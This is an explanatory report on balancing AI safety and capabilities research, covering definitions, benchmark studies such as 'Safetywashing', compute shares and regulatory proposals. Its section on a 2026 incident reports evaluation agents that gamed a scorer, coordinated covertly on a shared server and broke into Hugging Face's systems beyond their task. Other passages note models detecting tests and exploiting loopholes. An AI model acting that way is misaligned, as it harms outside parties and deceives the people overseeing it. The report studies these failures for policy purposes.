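# Whether AI safety research should be weighted as heavily as capabilities research, and how regulation can avoid chilling research

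## The two questions and the background they need

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research mainly makes them less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Companies, universities and governments fund both, but they spend much more on capabilities research.

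The first question is how to divide effort between safety and capabilities research. Some researchers want safety to get a comparable amount, which they put at a third or even half of research budgets. The second is how law can make AI companies more responsible for what they build without deterring research. The questions are connected because a government that wants more safety work may write rules to get it, and a badly drafted rule can deter research that nobody meant to restrict, including safety research.

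### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own exact test for who qualifies. The frontier developers whose staff appear most often in this dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes its behaviour by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce a model in stages.

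Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model. They may train it further on examples from one field or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct sums or working programs. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as tools for web access or a filter for harmful requests, and deploy it to customers or only within the company.

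Compute is the processing power this work requires, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute matters to the first question because safety and capabilities teams share the same supply, so a chip running one team's experiment is not available to the other. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical company disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to all other research and 19% to serving customers.

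Testing, which the field calls evaluation, covers what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Testing has become harder. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

The same company usually does both safety and capabilities research, mostly because it has the models. Studying how a frontier model goes wrong requires a lot of compute and access to the model, preferably including its weights and training records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models an almost endless source of insight. The two kinds of research also often use the same techniques. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model a better programmer, and it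 can also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Companies have a commercial motive for safety research too, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. As a result, the companies that profit from capabilities also control much of what anyone can learn about safety.

### From a call for one-third to the first legal duties

The best-known demand for comparable investment came in October 2023. TIME reported that 24 experts, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had released a paper asking large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. There was little binding law on AI at the time. China's rules on chatbots had taken effect that August, the European Union's AI Act was still going through the legislature, and the White House had voluntary commitments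 from 15 developers.

*Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* on 20 May 2024, on the eve of an AI summit in Seoul. In that version, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) keep the one-third figure because, they argue, safety research lags behind the risks. They also ask for government oversight, on condition that institutions protect low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy and scrutinise the few most powerful systems most closely. People who cite the paper for its budget demand tend to leave out this condition. So the second question is as old as the first, and critics were already raising it in 2023. TIME reported that some developers and commentators had warned that licences for advanced models would favour large companies able to bear the burden. Bengio called this "completely false", because only the companies building the largest models would need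 a licence.

Legal duties came later. The AI Act began to bind developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which covers frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

### Recursive self-improvement

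Two developments in 2026 then changed what people were arguing about. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. By 2026, developers had numbers to report on it.

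Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has the fullest set of figures. As of May 2026 the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A test that the company repeats with each new model gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

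Anthropic also tested models' judgement about what to try next. It took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models to propose the next step from the same starting point. A second model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. These results are much stronger evidence that models can carry out research than that they can direct it, and they come from a company with a commercial interest in them.

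Anthropic reserves the term for the extreme case, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says "we are not there yet". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats it as a spectrum from mundane uses of AI in programming to that extreme. The wider usage is more helpful here because the worry starts well before the extreme. If AI speeds up capabilities research while people still have to check the results at human speed, safety work falls behind even if its budget isn't cut. As an early sign of this, Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than colleagues can review it.

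The same automation might also speed up safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring. It is unclear whether automation will help safety as much as capabilities, and much of the case for slowing down depends on the answer.

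### The Hugging Face incident

The other development was a break-in during an evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) must break into software through a given weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform people use to share AI models and data.

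The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, each meant to work alone. An oversight in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another on a shared server for installing software and began using it as a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there.

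Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They carried on because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 joined the resulting attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

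METR acknowledges limits to its investigation. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad sequence of events does not rest on those agents alone, since it matches OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to that account, the agents involved in the incident ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. One of its teams had already seen agents using a message board in late May.

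Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that safety advocates had long feared a "warning shot" of this kind, and OpenAI used the same phrase. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. That is his personal forecast, not a finding by the investigators.

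The incident is mixed evidence that safety research needs more money. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. The company calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A bigger research budget does not fix a failure to use existing tools. But OpenAI also found that its training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, and better research might well have helped with that.

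The case raises a different problem for regulation. The evaluation was itself safety work, in which OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to find out how dangerous the models were. A law against such tests would have prevented the break-in, but it would also have kept OpenAI from measuring the danger. A law that covers only products on sale could miss the incident entirely, because the model chiefly responsible was internal. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover that model.

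### Spending more, slowing down and stopping

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and a later copy lists 1,386. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

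Amodei went further in September and called for slower gains in capability. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf objects that an industry should not be left to regulate itself, least of all on the advice of the company currently in the lead.

By this point people were using "AI safety" for at least three different demands, and much of the quarrelling comes from running them together.

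The mildest proposal is to spend more on safety, which doesn't require limiting how fast AI develops. In the University of Oxford's May 2024 press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Frank Hutter, a co-author of the *Science* paper, said that "we need more research on AI, not less", but that it should focus on making the technology safe.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it does not mean halting training. It also does not require more spending on safety. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. A company could do that by moving chips from research to serving paying customers, without giving its safety teams any more resources.

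The strongest demand is to stop AI development, at least temporarily. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. If the talks fail and China races ahead, Lifland thinks development should resume as slowly as the competition allows. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

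Individuals do sort themselves this way. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed both the pause letter and the 2023 paper. Pieter Abbeel, then chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant, signed only the paper, and told TIME that he preferred its cautiously optimistic tone to the alarm of the earlier letters.

The first two demands are separate in principle, but a fixed budget can link them. Suppose a company spends 95 units on capabilities and 5 on safety. If it raises safety to one-third of the same 100 units, capabilities research loses about 30% of its funding and presumably slows. To reach one-third without cutting capabilities, the company would have to expand the total to 142.5 units. It might find the money in a good year, but chips and experienced researchers are harder to add quickly. Where they are the limit, demanding that a company spend more on safety in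 practice also means demanding that it slow down.

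## What counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research

A company told to spend a third of its research budget on safety needs to know which projects count. It could judge a project by the researchers' intent, by its subject, or by its effect on capabilities and risk. These three tests often give different answers for the same project.

### Intention, topic and effect

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, define safety research by its intention. They describe it as mainly technical research that "aims to identify and avoid unintended AI behavior", and they admit that its boundaries are fuzzy. This definition fits how researchers talk about their work, and nobody has to predict how a project will turn out. But it can separate projects that are otherwise alike. "Disentanglement" research, for example, trains models that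 map onto the real world more clearly, which makes them easier to interpret, but Toner and Acharya left it out because researchers often pursue it for other reasons. By that test, two teams could run the same experiment and only one would be doing safety research, because their aims differed. A team that wants safer models could also publish a training method that mostly makes everyone's models more capable, and the work would still count as safety research.

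People who count safety papers usually classify them by topic, which is easier to check than motive. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the definition it uses, which covers research that tries to make AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" when used outside the lab. This usually includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, monitoring, and AI systems that cooperate well with people. It excludes most work on privacy, research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and papers that only make AI more accurate or efficient. It also usually excludes public policy research, even when that research discusses AI safety.

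ETO's staff used the definition to label a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote automatic labelling rules, some based on keywords, and kept those whose labels were right at least 74% of the time. It used the labels from these rules to train a classifier, which it ran on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO says the results are estimates and the definition is "broad by design". For example, a paper on helping image models handle unusual photographs counts as safety research because it falls under robustness, although a maker of self-driving cars would see the same work as an improvement in capabilities.

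The third test classifies work by its effects. In a November 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and drafts policy, Larsen and Dean count as capabilities compute anything with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They also count customer traffic that later feeds into training.

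Capability spillover is the gain in capability that safety research produces as a side effect, and a strict reading of this rule allows none. Suppose a team teaches a model not to cheat on programming tests, and the model ends up writing slightly better programs. The main effect is on safety, yet the whole project counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean don't hold to the strict reading throughout. Elsewhere they define other research as work with "minimal" capability side effects, and they write that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large gains out of compute they report as something else. In practice, that is a rule against spillovers above some size, which somebody would have to choose.

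This report defines each kind of research by its main effect, so the anti-cheating project does not count as capabilities work. But this definition requires a harder judgement, because someone has to weigh the safety effect against the capabilities effect, often before either has appeared. The size of spillovers also affects the case for funding safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model in which committing early to a fixed safety share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

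### What "Safetywashing" measured

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tries to draw the line between safety and capabilities research by measurement rather than argument. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The paper tests whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for such progress, measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't.

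Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They treat anything below 40% as low; the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

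| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
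| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked capability. They noticed that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. They warn against relying on that pattern without measuring each case.

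Even the choice of formula can decide the result. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a common measure of it, the Brier score, can be split in two:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score, a supposed test of calibration, is the sum of two terms. The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The refinement term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. But the refinement term is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score. In language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at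 95.5%, while the square root of the calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

The study is good evidence about benchmarks but weaker evidence about research projects. If scores on a test rise as models get more capable, bigger models will probably do better on it without safety funding, which is a reason to spend that money elsewhere. But some methods may raise the score without making a model more capable, and work on a benchmark with a low correlation may still improve capabilities. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability and several other areas because those had no well-established benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which already relied on the distinction they were testing. Its rule, given in *Research Projects*, is not to pursue work that makes models safer by making them generally more capable.

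Later studies support the warning but also complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often agreed only weakly with one another, so there may be no single property called "safety" for a definition to capture. They also found that BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report with new commercial models, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had criticized much the same misuse two years earlier.

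*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Ranking models on safe and unsafe records together gave a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. Ranking them only on how often they correctly passed safe records gave a correlation of 0.16, although this had been 0.85 for the first nine models. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are not a large sample either, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

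Tests can measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also finds that some agents recognise an action as unsafe but take it anyway, which is consistent with the gap between knowledge and behaviour in the 2024 results.

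### Hard cases

The oldest of these disputes is over training models on human preferences. People like answers that are polite and harmless, but also ones that are correct and clever, and the training rewards both. ETO counts this work as safety research because its topic is alignment, but the MT-Bench result suggests that much of it is capabilities research in its effect. The company and its customers get a more useful assistant. The public gains safety mainly from the part of the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, and a company could log that part separately.

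Robustness research is easier to divide. Success on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image models tend to get wrong, correlated with ordinary accuracy at 97.9%. Progress there mostly benefits whoever sells the image model. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability, and it protects the possible victims of misuse. Ren and colleagues show how little verbal arguments settle about whether robustness is a capability. One is that it obviously is, because self-driving cars need it. Another is that robustness is like resistance to poison, which doesn't make anyone more intelligent. The first argument is right about the kind of robustness ImageNet-A measures, and the second is right about resistance to jailbreaks.

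Misuse classifiers are among the clearest cases of safety research. They are separate programs that detect dangerous requests, and Larsen and Dean give them their own line in a company's accounts, at 4% of compute in their example. A classifier that detects questions about nerve agents protects the public without making the main model more capable. Good classifiers may also let a developer sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back, which indirectly advances capabilities if the revenue pays for more research. But if such indirect effects counted, nearly everything a company does would be capabilities research.

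Testing for dangerous capabilities can improve safety without making the model more capable. A developer that learns its model can help with a biological weapon can add safeguards or delay release, and governments can use the result too. But a task that is scored automatically can also be used for training. A team could train a model on ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to make it better at breaking into software. Larsen and Dean classify evaluations as internal use of models, which they divide into capabilities and safety, so the same test could fall into either category depending on how the company uses it.

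There is less evidence on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Toner and Acharya found it far more of a judgement call than robustness. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team has moved over the past year from trying to understand models completely towards present-day safety work. It now looks for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down, and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. This directly helps the people overseeing the model. It might also help the developer, because whoever finds out why training produced a bad habit may also learn how to train better. The size of that second benefit is a guess, and it probably depends on the project, since a monitor that raises an alarm reveals less about training than a full diagnosis does.

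The hardest case is using AI to automate safety research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous frmsaul (2026) calls this the AI companies' main plan for alignment and wants more benchmarks for it, so that models improve at safety research as quickly as they improve at capabilities research. The suggested tasks include resistance to jailbreaks and reinforcement learning from sparse reward (learning from rare feedback). A model that got good at the second task would be as useful to the team building its successor as to safety researchers. Safety gets most of the benefit when a company runs an existing model on safety experiments. But training a model to be a better safety researcher also makes it a better AI researcher, and whoever directs the model can use that ability for capabilities research too.

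### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Some people conclude from cases like these that the distinction is useless, and even supporters of pacing concede much of this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them when the company knows so much more about its own work. To estimate the effect of its proposals, it assumes that giving 25% of compute to safety would add as much capability as giving another 5% to capabilities research, a spillover of one-fifth. That figure is only an assumption, but it shows how much spillover people who favour the distinction expect.

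The usual reply is that a blurred line can still sort most projects. This seems right for compute at present, because compute is spread unevenly across projects. Training a more capable model is capabilities research by any of the three tests, and it uses far more chips than most projects whose classification is disputed. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, if the 4% of compute labeled as other research were all capabilities research, the capabilities share would rise from 64% to 68%, which wouldn't change anyone's view of the company.

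The reply is weaker for counts of papers and staff. A paper on preference training counts the same as one on a misuse classifier, so the hard cases make up more of the total. The unclear boundary also matters more as the safety share grows. A company that has to devote a quarter of its compute to safety has much more room for doubtful projects than one that devotes 4%, and a reason to include them.

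The distinction between safety and capabilities research is still useful despite their entanglement, but only for rough comparisons. It can show that a company spends many times more on capabilities than on safety, but it is too imprecise to tell whether a company that reports a safety share of 33% has really reached one-third.

### When money or legal duties depend on the answer

Ren and colleagues describe three reasons work gets labeled as safety research even without a legal incentive: papers from a safety team pass as safety papers because of who wrote them, companies want to look responsible, and applicants adjust their descriptions to please grantmakers. A legal quota would add a much stronger reason. Keyword-based rules like some of ETO's do little harm while nobody gains from the result, but a company with a quota to meet could quickly learn which words to use.

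Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition under which restricting capabilities work would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their activities to escape the restrictions. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements, but they want something narrower so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and outsiders keep their access to the models. If reviewers can't apply the narrower definition, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exception for safety work.

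They also mind calling harmless work "capabilities" much less than letting real capabilities work through, and they ignore projects that use little compute. That makes sense for a compute cap, which limits the fraction of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research, but it could hold back safety research. Under the 15% cap whose effects Larsen and Dean estimate, a safety project that also modestly advanced capabilities would compete for compute with the company's next model, and would probably lose. The projects most at risk would be large experiments on frontier models, which only these companies can run. A statistician counting papers would instead want errors in the two directions to cancel out, so a definition that suits a cap may be a poor one for measuring safety's share of research, and vice versa.

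Someone also has to check how companies classify their research. A company that reports its own compute allocation, as Anthropic does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, has an interest in how it draws the categories. Larsen and Dean warn that companies can misclassify projects without intending to deceive. They propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the companies say are not capabilities research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be selected. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outside auditors verify the whole allocation.

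Requiring publication might reduce the need to classify research as safety or capabilities. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would let a company count compute towards a safety minimum if it published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to limit the harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

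The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes instead to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources elsewhere. A regulator would still need to define a few dangerous activities, but not capabilities research as a whole. An academic lab studying preference training would then have much less reason to wonder whether its work fell under the definition.

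## What "as heavily" can mean, and how large safety's share is now

How close a company comes to weighting safety research as heavily as capabilities research can depend greatly on what is counted, so anyone who wants equal weight has to choose a measure first. The obvious measures are papers, researchers, money and compute. It also matters how much attention senior managers give to safety and how much good the next dollar or chip-hour would do in each kind of research, but these are harder to measure.

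### One company, several shares

A hypothetical company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and 250 of them work on safety. It spends another $4 billion a year on compute for research, of which its safety teams use 6%. It publishes 100 papers a year, and 60 of them are about safety because it keeps most of its capabilities results secret.

| Measure | Capabilities | Safety | Safety share |
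|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Researchers | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| Compute | $3.76 billion | $0.24 billion | 6% |
| Money (pay plus compute) | $4.51 billion | $0.49 billion | 9.8% |

All four percentages are correct. The company could truthfully advertise that most of its published research is about safety, while a critic could point out that capabilities research gets almost 16 times as much compute. Safety's share of the money is close to its share of compute because compute makes up 80% of the company's research budget.

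Now suppose the company responds to its critics by hiring another 500 safety researchers, so that the two groups are the same size. Safety's share of the money rises only to 18%, and its share of compute stays at 6%. Each safety researcher now has about $320,000 of compute a year, while each capabilities researcher has $5 million. Some of that gap is reasonable, since reading a model's transcripts takes far fewer chips than training a model. But a safety team that wants to repeat a training run to find the source of an unwanted behavior may need as many chips as the original run, and hiring more researchers doesn't provide them.

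The table leaves out senior attention. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release, while it hardened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A decision like this might do more for safety than a year of papers, but it adds nothing to the safety budget or headcount. It raises safety's share of compute only if the company leaves the idle chips out of the total.

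The value of the next unit of resources is a separate measure. A company gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on each kind of research does equal good, and that could happen with a safety share of 5% or of 50%. A small transfer of compute could help a lot if safety teams have good experiments waiting for chips, but it would do little if they are short of people who can interpret the results. So a low share doesn't prove that a company underspends on safety, though it is a reason to ask what the safety teams would do with more.

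### What the two targets ask for

The one-third target in the 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors is a minimum share of AI research budgets. It covers more than safety research in the sense used here, because a company could meet part of it with work on the ethics of ordinary uses. It also applies to each funder separately, so an industry average of one-third would not satisfy it if some companies spent almost nothing on such work.

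The one-to-one target is less well documented. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, writes that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio "as high as one to one", but does not quote either of them or say whether they meant money, people or compute. "As high as" also suggests the top of a range rather than a minimum. The safest reading is that one to one is a position a journalist attributed to them, while one-third is the figure they put their names to.

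The two targets also compare safety spending with different things. The one-third target compares it with the whole research budget, so safety gets one dollar for every two spent on all other research. The one-to-one target compares it with capabilities spending, so safety gets half the budget only if all research is either safety or capabilities. If 10% of the budget goes to research that is neither, such as using AI to study proteins, safety gets 45% under the one-to-one target.

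Safety's share depends even more on the total it is measured against. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, research without significant capability gains takes 4% of all the company's compute. But the company also uses compute to serve customers, and some of its chips are idle. Research takes only 68% of the total, so the same work is about 6% of research compute. Counting the company's misuse classifiers as safety research adds 4 percentage points to both figures, which raises the share to 8/72, or 11%.

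Larsen and Dean give a second version of the disclosure, in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities. Capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of all compute, and other research grows from 4% to 11%. Other research then makes up 37% of research compute, which passes the one-third mark. But much of that rise comes from the cut to capabilities research. If other research had stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of research compute would still have almost tripled, to 17%, without any additional safety experiments.

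### Safety's share of papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety made up 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, or about 30,000 articles, and that output grew by 315% over the period. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety's share of citations would be about 4%.

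These figures are out of date, and they are incomplete even for the years they cover. ETO counted articles with English titles or abstracts, so it missed work published only in Chinese. It also could not count research that companies kept private.

In a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), 2,328, or 4.2%, were about AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), so the 2026 figure is a better guide to the present than the average. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place when the count was made.

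The two counts differ partly because they sort papers differently. ETO's broad definition takes in fairness and explainability. For the conference count, a language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- safety of frontier models, including misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only papers in the first class count as safety. Their share is larger than ETO's, even though this definition is narrower. The later dates explain much of the difference. The venues probably matter too, because ETO's total includes AI articles from every field, while the three conferences concentrate on machine-learning methods.

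Some of the safety papers at the conferences are hard to classify as safety, including the 457 counted under alignment training. Without those, safety's share over the eight years falls from 4.2% to 3.4%. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. These numbers may be low partly because safety researchers publish a lot in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which the count doesn't include.

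Safety's share looks much larger among papers on generative AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers (18%) and 795 of the universities' 6,104 (13%) as safety and reliability research. They define this field broadly, including policy research and work on making products more reliable, and compare it only with other work on generative AI. They also report a total of 9,439 papers, more than the 8,261 in the two groups, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

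The companies' higher share doesn't show that they care more about safety than universities do. A company loses little by publishing a paper on testing models for bias, but a paper on a better training method helps its competitors. Strauss and colleagues say companies are keeping more of their findings internal. As that happens, safety's share of their published research can rise even if its share of all their research stays the same.

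*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* ran into this problem when comparing individual companies. Finke had a language model sort 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title alone. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. Another noted that frontier developers seldom publish research that would improve frontier models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes its work in other sciences. Finke had already warned that the measure's connection to the thing of interest was doubtful, and these objections are strong enough that the trends shouldn't count for much.

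### Safety's share of compute

Compute figures have to come from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The other 94% is almost 16 times as much. The total covers only research and development, not everything the company runs.

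The estimate covers only one week, and the start or end of a large training run could shift the percentage without any change in the company's priorities. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, though it says it will let evaluators from several outside organisations verify measurements like this one from inside the company. It also says it would expect the numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

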